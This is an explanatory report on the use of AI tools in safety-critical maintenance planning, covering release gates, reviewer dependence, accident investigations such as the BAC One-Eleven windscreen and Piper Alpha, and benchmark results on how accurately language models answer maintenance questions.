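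The maintenance system should log the source documents itself, because a language model can cite a drawing it never received or the wrong revision of one it did. The software that fetches documents for the model has a reliable list of what it sent.

The model version matters because faults in a model repeat. If a site learns that one version confuses two alloy names, it can search for every package that used that version and check those stems. Without the version number, it would have to recheck every stem that any AI tool had recommended. The FAA circular has similar guidance for electronic record systems, under which operators should track software revisions and their effect on the records, and tell the local FAA office when a revision affects data quality or how people enter, view or access records. A new version of a model that drafts maintenance records could well count as such a revision.

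### Limiting what the language model can say

A release gate catches errors after someone has already spent time on them. Engineers can also restrict the information a language model draws on, which should leave reviewers with fewer errors to find.

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system that divides the work between two programs. A diagnostic engine called PRO-AID finds the fault, and the language model GPT-4 only explains it. PRO-AID contains equations that hold when a plant is healthy. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat one stream loses should roughly equal the heat the other gains. When sensor readings break an equation by more than normal noise would explain, something is wrong, and each fault breaks its own set of equations. A component called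 the symbolic engine selects the plant information, sensor statistics and diagnostic results that GPT-4 receives.

The test used a liquid sodium loop. Operators added 10°C to one temperature sensor's reading, and about a minute later five of the equations no longer balanced. Only one fault fitted that pattern. GPT-4 correctly reported the faulty sensor and, when asked, explained why the other faults didn't fit.

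Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release claiming that the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because it covered only one artificial fault and the researchers did not count errors over a large set of questions. In the printed example, two equations that use different sensors have the same name, which may be an error by GPT-4 or in the data it received. The system also lets operators ask anything, and it uses GPT-4 to interpret sensor statistics, a task with more opportunities for error.

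*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes another way to apply the constraint. The system takes its facts from a knowledge graph, a structured map of components and how they depend on each other. Depending on the question, it either runs a diagnostic tool on the graph or puts the relevant part of the graph into the model's prompt. Its developers report that it did well on 60 questions about a nuclear application. That is a better test than a single fault, but 60 questions are too few to measure rare errors.

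The division of labour at Argonne matters a lot. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested what happens when a language model makes the final diagnosis. Seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed faults in 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. They were right 64.67% of the time when working alone and 77.43% when they also saw a specialist diagnostic program's answer. The specialist program alone scored 83.33%, so adding a language model made the final answer worse.

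Most of the loss came from the models not using correct advice. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the model's own answer was wrong, and the models kept a wrong answer in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the specialist wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer only 15 times. Telling the models how to weigh the two answers did not remove the deficit. Kim chose a specialist program that made enough errors to study, so the gap would differ in a real plant, and it might be larger with a better specialist.

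With a release gate, the system should store the diagnostic engine's answer as the diagnosis and the language model's text next to it as an explanation. A disagreement between the two is a good reason to send the case to a person, because at least one of them was right 92.76% of the time in Kim's test.

### Counting the errors that get through

A gate can block a recommendation that nobody has checked, but not one that somebody has checked badly. A wrong recommendation that passes every check and reaches operations is called an escape. A simple product gives the expected number:

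escapes = recommendations × error rate × miss rate of each check

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones, so 10 get through. If a second reviewer works independently and also misses 20%, only 2 of those 10 get through. If the second reviewer instead relies on the same AI summary as the first, and so misses 60%, 6 get through, which is three times as many.

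The 60% figure matches a standard formula from nuclear safety. The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out a method called THERP, which includes five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. If *k* is the chance that a reviewer working independently would miss an error, and *a* is the degree of dependence, the chance of missing an error that the previous reviewer missed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. With *k* at 20%, the invented example gives these results.

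| Dependence | Value of *a* | Second reviewer's miss rate | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 3.1 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10.0 |

The evidence for the values of *a* is weak. Analysts have used them for over four decades, but Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody documented a technical basis for them. Yang and Park estimated the values from the errors of students who operated a simplified nuclear simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions, and the actions were steps in starting a reactor, not checks on paperwork. The results suggest that dependence can be strong, but a site can't use them to decide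 which row of the table applies to its reviewers.

Asking what makes a second check independent is more useful than asking which value of *a* to use. In IDHEAS-DEP, the NRC's newer method for such cases, analysts start by looking for what links two failures. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers another method for estimating human error, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace most of the dependence between larger tasks to a shared wrong idea of the situation. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee independence, because everyone in an organisation can share the same wrong idea. New information can break this dependence, as long as people don't explain it away.

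According to Whaley and Kelly, the second reviewer's chance of missing an error also depends on why the first reviewer missed it. If the first reviewer understood the job but skipped a line, the next reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss the same error. If an AI summary convinced the first reviewer that the stem is K-500, a colleague who reads that summary will probably believe it too. The second reviewer should therefore open the certificate and the drawing before seeing the summary or the first reviewer's conclusion.

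The escape formula assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot, but confusion between two similar alloy names is much harder to spot than a missing page. It also treats errors as independent, although a model that misreads one drawing may put the same mistake in fifty packages. And it counts only the recommendations that the tool makes, so it leaves out any hazard that the tool never mentions. Swain and Guttmann considered their own probabilities good enough to compare one arrangement with another and to make rough comparisons between plants. Use of the escape formula should be limited to similar comparisons.

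Even so, it shows that a better tool doesn't always mean fewer escapes. If the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the single reviewer comes to trust the tool and misses half of its errors, 10 errors still escape.

### Ten hours of review in one shift

How many errors reviewers miss depends partly on how much time they have, and AI tools can produce changes much faster than people can check them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool proposes 40 changes in a shift and each takes 15 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 10 hours, so one reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have to cut each review to 12 minutes and take no breaks. A second review of every change would double the total to 20 hours.

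A serious objection to release gates is that reviewers will probably start to approve changes in bulk if the queue is too long to finish in a shift. The signatures will be genuine, but nobody will have read the changes. The maintenance system could require a separate signature for each change, but a tired reviewer can click 40 times almost as easily as once.

One remedy is to grade the review by consequence, much as the Navy grades its controls. The next table compares graded review with a single 15-minute review of everything, using the same 40 changes, 5% error rate and 20% miss rate.

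| Consequence of an error | Changes per shift | Graded review | Hours per shift | Escapes in 100 shifts, graded | Escapes in 100 shifts, one review for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | Two independent reviewers | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Medium | 14 | One reviewer | 3.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Low | 20 | One reviewer, one change in five | 1.0 | 84 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | | 7.5 | about 99 | 40 |

Reviewers can finish graded review within the shift, and it cuts the most dangerous escapes by four-fifths. It also more than doubles the total number of escapes, because most low-consequence changes go through unread. This is worthwhile only if the low-consequence changes are in fact harmless. When a sampled change is wrong, a sensible site would also check similar changes, which would reduce the 84 escapes.

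Nobody reads 16 of the low-consequence changes in each shift, and EASA's proposed qualification test limits a site's freedom to leave changes unread. Unless the tool is qualified, the lowest grade should contain only changes that can't affect safety, such as a corrected telephone number on a work order. Every other change needs at least one proper review, which may well push the total review time back over eight hours.

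The site could limit the AI tool by having the maintenance system stop accepting new drafts once those in the queue need more review time than the reviewers have left in the shift. That would annoy people who bought the tool to save time, but a shortage of reviewers would then lead to a visible queue instead of rushed approvals.

### Delay

The other common objection is that gates make people wait. ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, and other industry groups made a version of this objection in joint comments on a draft change to the FAA's circular on electronic signatures. They objected that the draft calls for FAA "acceptance" of record systems even where no regulation requires approval, which forces companies to wait for the agency and burdens both sides. Their complaint is about permission to use a record system, not about signing off repairs, but it applies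 to any gate with a condition that nobody can justify. The site should be able to name the accident or error that each condition would prevent, and drop any condition for which it can't.

Waiting can also be dangerous. A suspended job may leave a cooling pump out of service, or a pipe open with only one valve holding back the sea. A gate therefore needs an emergency override. A named officer could sign a reason for letting the job continue for a fixed time, after which the system would block it again. The AI tool could not use or request the override.

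The emergency route could become the normal one because it is quicker. Somebody outside the maintenance team should count the overrides each month and read the reasons. If most overrides have the same reason, such as a test pump that can never reach the approved pressure, the site should fix the package or the pump.

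## Accident investigations: how approvals failed without AI

A site that must name an accident for each of its gate conditions can find several in investigation reports. In the seven cases below, none of which involved an AI tool, people approved work, parts or equipment based on something that was wrong, missing or out of date.

The evidence for these cases is uneven. Five led to full official investigations. The AOG Technics fraud was discovered before any known crash, and the public account of the death aboard USS Helena comes mainly from a naval officer's article.

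### Materials

On 10 June 1990 a British Airways BAC One-Eleven was climbing through 17,300 feet on its way from Birmingham to Malaga when its left windscreen blew out. The escaping air pushed the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him for about 20 minutes until the co-pilot landed at Southampton. The captain survived with broken bones and frostbite.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the accident to the windscreen bolts. According to its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), 84 of the 90 bolts were about 0.026 inches too thin, and the other six were 0.1 inches too short.

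A shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen between about three and five in the morning, on his first night shift in about five weeks. Two of his engineers were absent. Nobody needed the aircraft the next day, but a team was due to wash it at 6:30, so he did the job himself to have it ready.

Some of the old bolts were corroded or had damaged heads, so he decided to replace them. The parts catalogue specified A211-8D bolts, but he didn't look this up, because he was satisfied that the bolts he had just removed were the right ones and thought the search would take too long. But most of them were A211-7Ds, which have the right thickness but are too short, although they had held the old windscreen in place for four years.

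The manager took a bolt to the store and correctly matched it to a drawer of A211-7Ds. The stores supervisor, who had been in the job for about 16 years, told him that the windscreen took 8Ds, but didn't insist. The drawer held only four or five bolts, so the manager drove to an unstaffed store on the other side of the airfield. There, in poor light, he held his bolt against the ones in the drawers and took those that looked identical. They were A211-8Cs, which are one size thinner.

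The thin bolts went into the nuts because they had the same thread pitch as the right ones. The maintenance manual specified a torque of 15 pound-force inches, but the manager asked for 20. The storeman set a screwdriver to release at 20, and the manager checked the setting. In later tests, thin bolts slipped in the nuts at an average of 4.7 pound-force inches and never held beyond 12. The slipping felt much like the screwdriver's clutch releasing, and the manager's left hand covered the bolt head while he tightened it. The bolt heads also sat too deep in their holes. The AAIB thought this was easy to see in good conditions, but the manager was stretching across the aircraft's nose from a badly placed platform.

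He then certified his own work. The form recorded that he had replaced the windscreen and that a functional check of its heating was satisfactory, and a pre-printed declaration stated that the aircraft was fit for release. The approval was valid because British Airways' procedures, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority had accepted, let one authorised engineer do most jobs and sign for them without an independent check. On this aircraft, only control systems needed a second inspection. The rules had a wider category, "Vital Points", where a single assembly error could cause a catastrophe, but it did not apply to older large aircraft. Even where it applied, the authority did not interpret it to cover parts with many fasteners. There was also no requirement to pressurise the cabin on the ground, so the windscreen was first exposed to cabin pressure with 81 passengers aboard.

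The approval provided no independent check because the person who chose the bolts was the only one who had checked them. Requiring a second inspector or a pressure test before release would probably have kept the aircraft on the ground. The AAIB found that an independent final inspection would have had a high probability of detecting the error.

The gate's condition on material identity is harder to apply to these bolts than to a valve stem. The bolts have no marking to scan, because the British Standard for them puts the part number on the packet instead. Once a bolt was out of its packet, staff could identify it only by measuring it. The drawer labels were also unreliable. In the unstaffed store, 269 drawers had both a label and stock, but only 163 of them contained nothing but the parts on the label.

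The Air Transat accident started with a mismatch that was there to find in the paperwork. On 24 August 2001 one of the airline's Airbus A330s ran out of fuel over the Atlantic on its way from Toronto to Lisbon. The pilots glided it to an airfield in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. Portugal's accident investigators reported in *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004) that a fuel tube on the right engine had fractured after a hydraulic tube pressed against it. (The pilots made the loss worse by feeding fuel from the other side of the aircraft to the leaking engine.)

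Mechanics had changed that engine about a week earlier. The replacement was on loan, met an older modification standard than the engine they removed, and arrived without a hydraulic pump. They took the newer pump from the removed engine and found that it clashed with the fuel tube, so they took the newer fuel tube as well but kept the older hydraulic tube. A service bulletin from Rolls-Royce, the engine's manufacturer, explained which parts belonged together. The lead technician learned of the bulletin during the job but couldn't open it on the company's network, so he relied on what colleagues told him.

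The airline had approved a straightforward engine change and released the aircraft on that basis. Neither the engine's arrival inspection nor the job planning had picked up the difference in standard, so it was left to the mechanics to notice it. A condition on materials at the approval gate would have had to cover the parts as a set, with the pump and both tubes at compatible standards. Deciding to fetch a different fuel tube changed the materials, so the job should have been suspended until somebody had read the bulletin.

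A visual inspection of the finished work could still have missed the fault, because the mechanics had used some force to make a gap between the two tubes. The gap closed only when hydraulic pressure pushed the tube back to its natural position.

AOG Technics, a London parts dealer, sold engine parts with forged release certificates, the documents that approve parts for use. Many of the parts were small items such as bolts, washers and seals, and most were for the CFM56, the engine on many older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. In 2023 engineers at TAP Air Portugal questioned a part that looked older than its papers indicated, and one of the engine's manufacturers confirmed that the certificate was false. Airlines and repair companies then had to look for suspect parts in more than 100 engines.

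Storekeepers had accepted these parts, and engineers had released engines with them, relying on certificates that the named companies had never issued. Comparing a forged certificate with the order would not expose it, because a competent forger makes the two match. To catch the forgery, the approval gate would have to require confirmation from the company named on the certificate, using contact details that didn't come from the seller. Telephoning about every washer would be far too slow, but a manufacturer could publish a searchable register of the certificates it has issued.

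### Tests

On 8 January 2003 an Air Midwest Beechcraft 1900D pitched up steeply after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed, killing all 21 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained why in *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004). On the night of 6 January a mechanic had adjusted the cables to the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. His adjustment left the pilots with only about half the normal travel for pushing the nose down. The aircraft flew several times in this condition, but on the last flight it was also badly tail-heavy, and the remaining travel was not enough to bring the nose down.

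The mechanic had not done this job on this type of aircraft before, and a quality assurance inspector was training him as he worked. They skipped steps in the rigging procedure because they thought a simple tension adjustment didn't need them. According to the NTSB, one of the skipped steps would probably have revealed the mistake. The same inspector then approved the work.

The job therefore had the second signature that US airline rules require for critical work, from someone who had not adjusted the cables himself. But the inspector had helped decide how the mechanic would do the job, so he was unlikely to object to omissions he had already agreed to. For that reason, his approval provided no real check, although on paper it looked much stronger than the one at British Airways.

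A gate could have caught this by requiring a result for every step of the procedure and blocking the job if any were blank, unless someone outside the job approved the omission. It could also have required someone to move the controls through their full range and measure how far the elevator travelled. This outcome test is better because it would have exposed the fault whichever step the mechanic had skipped. The NTSB noted that no rule required a complete functional check after work on critical flight systems.

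### Changes of work phase

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea with two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. On the evening of 6 July 1988 one pump stopped, and the night shift couldn't restart it. The other pump was out of service for maintenance, but the overhaul had not yet begun, so the crew had reason to think the pump was intact. They didn't know that a different team had removed its relief valve for testing and left a metal plate over the open pipe.

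Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) that the accident probably began when the crew restarted the pump and condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Most of the platform ended up on the seabed, so Cullen had to reconstruct the start of the accident from survivors' accounts, expert evidence and tests.

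The pump and the valve had separate permits. The valve team had suspended its permit for the night, and that permit was not in the control room, where the night shift might have seen it. The day shift didn't mention the valve at handover. The pump's permit did not refer to the valve's, so someone could read it carefully and still not learn about the valve work. Restarting the pump moved it from maintenance back to operation, and the gate condition for that step must concern the state of the equipment. Nobody should be able to restore power to a pump until every open or suspended job on it and its connected pipes is closed.

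Unlike on Piper Alpha, where the record was in the wrong place, nobody created a record in the Alaska Airlines case. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of one of the airline's Boeing 737-9s, which was nearly new, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived. The NTSB's 2025 report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair damaged rivets next to it, and had closed it without the bolts.

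Boeing's process required a removal record for this kind of work. The record would have led to an inspection after the workers closed the plug. Without it, Boeing's system listed no unfinished job on the plug, and the aircraft continued to delivery. This happened in production, but the same mistake could happen during maintenance.

A release gate that blocks on missing information would not necessarily have helped, because there was no job for opening the plug, and so no empty field to detect. If reaching the rivets requires opening the plug, the rivet package should include from the start opening it, refitting the four bolts and inspecting them. The gate should then hold the rivet job open until someone has signed for all three.

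Much less is known about the death aboard USS Helena. On 24 May 2024, a 22-year-old sonar technician died on the attack submarine at the pier in Norfolk, Virginia. Military Times' *Navy investigating sailor's fatal electrocution aboard submarine* (2024) reported that the Naval Criminal Investigative Service was investigating and that the Navy had declined to give further details.

Lieutenant Alana Davis writes in *Tag, You're It*, an October 2026 article for the Center for International Maritime Security, that the sailor died from accidentally touching a live 440-volt panel "improperly returned to service following a tagout for maintenance". Tag-out is the Navy's term for isolating equipment and hanging warning tags, as the crew did for the seawater valve. Davis was on the staff of a submarine squadron when she heard about the death. Her account is one sentence long and is not an official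 finding.

If she is right, somebody treated the panel as ready for power when it wasn't safe to be near. "Improperly" could mean a missing cover, a wrong connection or steps in the wrong order, each of which would need a different check. The gate condition is again the state of the equipment. A log with every tag cleared shows that sailors have removed the tags, but somebody still has to look at the panel before the power comes back on.

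### Errors that did no harm

Investigators studied these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often approvals fail or how often the same shortcut does no damage.

The British Airways report offers limited evidence on the second question. Before anyone knew that the bolts were too thin, the airline suspected that they were too short. It checked the length of every fourth windscreen bolt across its One-Eleven fleet and found 41 short bolts on two aircraft. Another airline checked its four One-Elevens and found 107 short bolts on two of them. None of these aircraft had lost a windscreen. British Airways then inspected all the bolt heads for the thin type, and every aircraft passed.

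Wrong bolts were therefore fairly common in this small group of aircraft, although the kind that caused the accident was apparently rare. British Airways changed about a dozen of these windscreens a year, but nobody counted how many of those jobs used bolts matched by eye. The AAIB cited industrial studies that found 400 to 600 near misses for every serious accident, but those figures come from other kinds of work and can't replace the missing count.

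British Airways and the AAIB also disagreed about whether the night was typical. British Airways pointed to the manager's exemplary record as proof that his mistakes were an isolated lapse. The AAIB thought this very unlikely, because he had an explanation for every shortcut even after seeing the full list of his errors. It concluded that he had probably been ignoring procedures for a long time, and that he had also misperceived some things that night. The AAIB's argument is more convincing, since someone who had lapsed on only one night would normally recognise it afterwards. If it's correct, many of his earlier signatures were also less reliable than they seemed, and nobody found out because no parts came off the aircraft.

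Hindsight affects the gate conditions too, because the missing check is easy to name after an accident. A site that adopted every condition suggested by these seven cases would also delay a lot of sound work, and the reports can't show whether any gain in safety would justify the delay.

### What a tool could find in the records

The table separates what an AI records checker might have found from what someone could have found only by examining the equipment. The middle column is a judgement, not a test result.

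| Case | Possible finding in the records | Finding that needed the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways 5390 | No part number for the new bolts | 84 bolts too thin for their nuts |
| Air Transat 236 | Two engines with different modification standards | Tubes that touched under hydraulic pressure |
| AOG Technics | Certificates missing from the manufacturer's files, if the tool could search them | A part too worn for its papers |
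| Air Midwest 5481 | Steps with no result, if the card listed each step | An elevator with half its downward travel |
| Piper Alpha | A suspended permit for the same pump's relief valve | A plate that leaked |
| Alaska Airlines 1282 | A rivet repair that required an open plug, with no removal record | Four missing bolts |
| USS Helena | Unknown | The actual condition of the panel |

Air Transat and Piper Alpha are the best cases for such a tool. In the Air Transat case, the modification standard of each engine was available on paper, and software can easily compare long lists of that kind, which people find tedious. On Piper Alpha, a search for every permit connected with the pump would have been enough, and that doesn't require AI if the permits are in a well-organised database. A language model would be more useful where one team writes "relief valve" and another writes only a tag number,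 or where the permits are scans of handwritten forms.

A tool would have to do more in the Alaska case. It would have to infer that the plug must have been opened, because those rivets can't be replaced with it closed, and then flag the missing record of the opening. A current language model might well do this if someone gave it the drawings and asked the right question, but the accident provides no evidence either way.

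The British Airways case is the hardest for a records tool. If the form had required a part number for the bolts, the manager would honestly have entered "A211-7D", because he believed that he was fitting those. A tool that checked the entry against the catalogue would have flagged it, because the catalogue specified 8Ds. Someone might then have checked the windscreen and noticed the sunken bolt heads. That could have prevented the accident, even though the tool would have detected only that 7Ds were the wrong part, and not that the manager had fitted different bolts from the ones he intended, which was the error that caused the accident.

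Even if he had listened to the stores supervisor, he could have gone to the same dark store for 8Ds, picked out the same thin bolts by eye and written "A211-8D" on the form. The form would have matched the catalogue, and the windscreen would still have blown out. Someone who only reads the paperwork cannot tell that a bolt differs from it if the paperwork is consistent.

An AI model could also have confirmed the wrong bolt if it had relied on the drawing in the catalogue. The drawing for this version of the aircraft showed only one bolt, an A211-7D for the neighbouring window. The correct bolts for the windscreen were listed in the text.

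Quality auditors reviewed the Birmingham station's paperwork every six months. Local managers also sampled finished work, and seven of their reports from before the accident listed 65 deficiencies, all minor. The AAIB concluded that none of this had exposed the manager's habits because nobody directly monitored how he worked. Some staff knew that the unstaffed store was in disorder and had mentioned it informally, but nobody at Birmingham had reported it through the system meant for such problems. An AI tool would have read the records faster, but they contained no warning of either problem.

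Software can help check a physical part if it uses data from the part itself. The heads of the thin bolts had 27% less area than the correct ones, and British Airways used that difference to check the rest of its fleet by eye. A camera system could plausibly detect the same difference. An electronic torque wrench that logged the torque on each bolt would have shown that 84 bolts never reached 15 pound-force inches.

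Such checks have weaknesses too. A photograph of Air Transat's two tubes, taken before the hydraulic system was pressurized, would have shown a satisfactory gap between them. Someone also has to examine the image for the right thing. During the Alaska investigation, the NTSB published a photograph that Boeing staff had shared by text message while discussing the cabin interior. It shows the door plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

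### Tag-outs planned with AI

Davis would bring AI into the job earlier, when sailors decide what to shut off. She says the Navy's tag-out manual is more than 100 pages long. For routine jobs, such as making a submarine safe for divers, the procedure already lists every component that sailors must reposition and tag. For a broken component, sailors have to work out a separate plan from the system around it. Davis proposes to modernise this process with machine learning and 3D computer models of the ship. She expects this to make maintenance safer and faster, and to provide a foundation for tools that prioritise maintenance.

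She bases her case for speed on figures from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Between 2015 and 2020, 75% of planned maintenance periods for submarines and aircraft carriers ran late, and the average delay for submarines was 225 days. The main causes included unplanned work and a shortage of shipyard workers. Quicker tag-out planning might free some of the shipyard workers' time, but it wouldn't prevent the unplanned work.

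A good model of the ship could plausibly improve safety, for example by showing that a panel has a second power supply that is easy to miss on a flat drawing. But the model shows the ship as its designers or the last update recorded it, which may differ from the ship the crew has to work on that day. If a temporary cable isn't in the model, a plan based on the model will leave it live.

The proposal also does not address the failure behind the death that introduces it. By Davis's account, the failure aboard Helena came when the panel went back into service after the maintenance, so even a perfect list of switches to open would not have prevented it. To help, the tool would also have to control the steps for restoring power, and it would need evidence of the panel's real condition from a sensor or a second sailor.

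Two other Navy lieutenants, Greenbaum and Freschi, propose something similar for nuclear propulsion plants in *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*. Their small language model would run on a single workstation aboard the ship and search the ship's manuals and maintenance history. If a sailor described a noisy pump, for example, the tool would produce a quality assurance package with the parts, repair steps and required isolations. They write that preparing this package now takes several hours, and that the work authorisations and tag-outs take several more.

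In this design, each source appears in a window next to the draft, and the sailor checks the recommendations against the cited manuals rather than a summary. But if the tool leaves out a valve, the draft has no citation for that valve that the sailor could open.

A model can still misread the right page, so Greenbaum and Freschi go too far when they also claim that searching verified documents would remove "the danger of hallucinations". Elsewhere they are more careful, warning that a tool without the full design documents could give inaccurate and incomplete recommendations, and they want it to remain advisory. Both articles are proposals by officers with direct experience of the work, and neither reports a trial.

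Greenbaum and Freschi's strongest argument may be the time that sailors spend looking things up. They write that finding the right part can take hours. The British Airways manager skipped the catalogue because he expected a long search. A tool that found the part number "A211-8D" in a few seconds would have removed that reason, though he would still have needed to measure the bolts.

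## Benchmark tests: how accurate AI is at maintenance tasks

Researchers can measure whether a tool finds the right part number or maintenance step by giving it a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks related to maintenance now cover exam questions, manual searches, scheduling and the analysis of work orders. Most of the scores below are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to today's tools. The individual mistakes are more useful because they show what a reviewer has to catch.

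### Answering from memory

The broadest of these tests, *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), covers airliners and business jets. It tested a dozen language models on seven tasks, using material from textbooks, exams, fault manuals and real fault cases. Five of the tasks closely resemble the work of a planner or troubleshooter.

| Task | Size of test | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
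| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 6,974 questions on 12 aircraft types | 68.87% | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
| Name the aircraft system at fault | 100 faults | 84% | Kimi-K2 |
| Decide whether a manual entry fits a fault | 5,984 pairs | 86.92% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Answer an open technical question | 202 questions | 61.88 out of 100 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
| Suggest the next likely causes of a fault | 50 cases | 58 out of 100 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |

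One exam question offers four possible locations for a power control unit labelled 1VE. The models had no manual, so they had to rely on their training or guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Telling a model to reason at length before answering made little difference overall. That makes sense for questions like this one, since reasoning can't establish where the manufacturer put the unit.

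Scores also varied a lot between aircraft. The best model overall got 82.45% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 but only 54.39% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. A likely reason is that people have written far more about the A320. If so, models would probably do even worse from memory on a submarine, whose manuals are mostly not public.

The matching task is the closest of the five to checking a certificate, because Zhang and colleagues picked wrong entries that closely resembled the right ones. Three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches, so a program that rejected every pair would have scored 75%. This makes the high best score less impressive, and eight of the 13 model set-ups scored below 75%.

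GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the open questions by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and gave full marks if the answer covered the core content. Its instructions didn't mention deducting marks for false additions, so an answer could contain all the right steps plus a dangerous one and still get full marks.

### Finding the right page

Maintenance staff are supposed to work from the manual, so a more realistic test gives the model access to it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software divides the documents into pieces and converts each piece into numbers that represent its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the pieces with the most similar numbers and puts them into the language model's prompt. The model is then meant to write its answer from those pieces.

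Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built such a system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. It treats every page as an image so it can find diagrams and tables as well as text. They tested the search on 400 questions that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the manual. Two maintenance researchers and two licensed mechanics checked the questions and answers.

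The search ranked the right page first for 69% of questions and in the top five for 93%. It did best on specifications, where the right page was always in the top five, and worst on diagrams, where the right page was outside the top five for about one question in six.

A mechanic using the system may get worse results than these. Many of the questions use the manual's wording, such as "0.25-inch notch location at the door low point", which makes the page easier to find. The safety questions also contain a hint that there is something to look for. One asks which caution applies when installing an avionics unit called the GIA 63, but a mechanic who doesn't know about the caution would only ask how to install the unit. The system failed this question even with the hint. The procedure starts on page 333 and the caution is on page 336, after two pages of figures, and the software had no way to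 link the pages.

GPT-4.1 answered 100 of the questions using the five retrieved pages. The average score was 87.2%, which measures how similar in meaning each answer was to the reference answer. Ha and colleagues did not report how many answers were correct. One answer gave exactly the right torque range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, and scored 86.6%, slightly below average. The same sentence with the wrong torque might well have scored nearly as high.

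### A procedure without its first step

One of their failures, on a question about how to remove a VHF radio antenna, shows why that matters. In the three-step procedure on page 337, the mechanic turns off the master switch, removes four screws and their washers, and pulls the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable.

The search returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the installation, and four other wrong pages. GPT-4.1 then made up a five-step procedure based on the drawings. The steps are to disconnect the cable from the base of the antenna, then remove the screws, the antenna, the gasket and any loose hardware. The procedure is clear and well organised, and it refers to real figures in the manual, but it never mentions the master switch.

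The order is also wrong, but a mechanic would probably notice that, because the manual has them pull the antenna off before disconnecting the cable. The missing switch is much easier to overlook. An experienced mechanic might turn the power off out of habit, but a new one who trusted the answer could work on the antenna with the power on.

Suppose a planner copied this answer onto a work card. The mechanic would sign all five steps, the radio would probably pass its test, and the record would have no gaps. A release gate that blocks empty fields would not stop the job, because the card has no field for the master switch. The engineer would then release the aircraft on the false basis that the work had followed the manual. Omitting the step on an antenna job might not harm the aircraft, but if the missing step were to close the valve between an open pipe and the sea, the crew could flood a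 compartment.

A reviewer who checked only the answer's references would miss the omission, because the figures do show a cable, screws and a gasket. To catch it, the reviewer has to find the removal procedure independently and compare every step.

### The right number for another plant

Idaho National Laboratory found a similar problem in nuclear documents. The documents were applications to raise a reactor's power, not work packages, but the tools had to find plant-specific limits in thousands of pages, as maintenance planners do.

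In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) gave a RAG system 6,662 pages of documents for the Farley nuclear plant. They asked it for the design pressure of the containment, the structure around the reactor that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident. The system answered 55 pounds per square inch, but Farley's figure is 54. It had retrieved a generic document for that reactor design that gives 55 in square brackets, which probably mark numbers that each plant should replace with its own.

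If a planner used 55 as an upper limit in a test, a reading of 54.5 would pass when it should fail. The model, Microsoft's Phi-3, was small, and a better one might have recognised the brackets as a warning. But even a better model could not have found the right figure on the page it received.

The laboratory tried stronger systems on the same kind of question. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, asked five systems for the containment design pressure at six plants or units. Three systems got two of the six right and one got four. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a "deep research" mode that searches and reasons for several minutes, got all six. But it gave wrong answers when the researchers reworded the question about one plant, adding only that the answer should be "in psig", the unit they wanted anyway.

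Many of the wrong figures were close to the right ones, such as 53 instead of 50 or 42 instead of 45. A reviewer who only checks whether a number looks reasonable would accept them.

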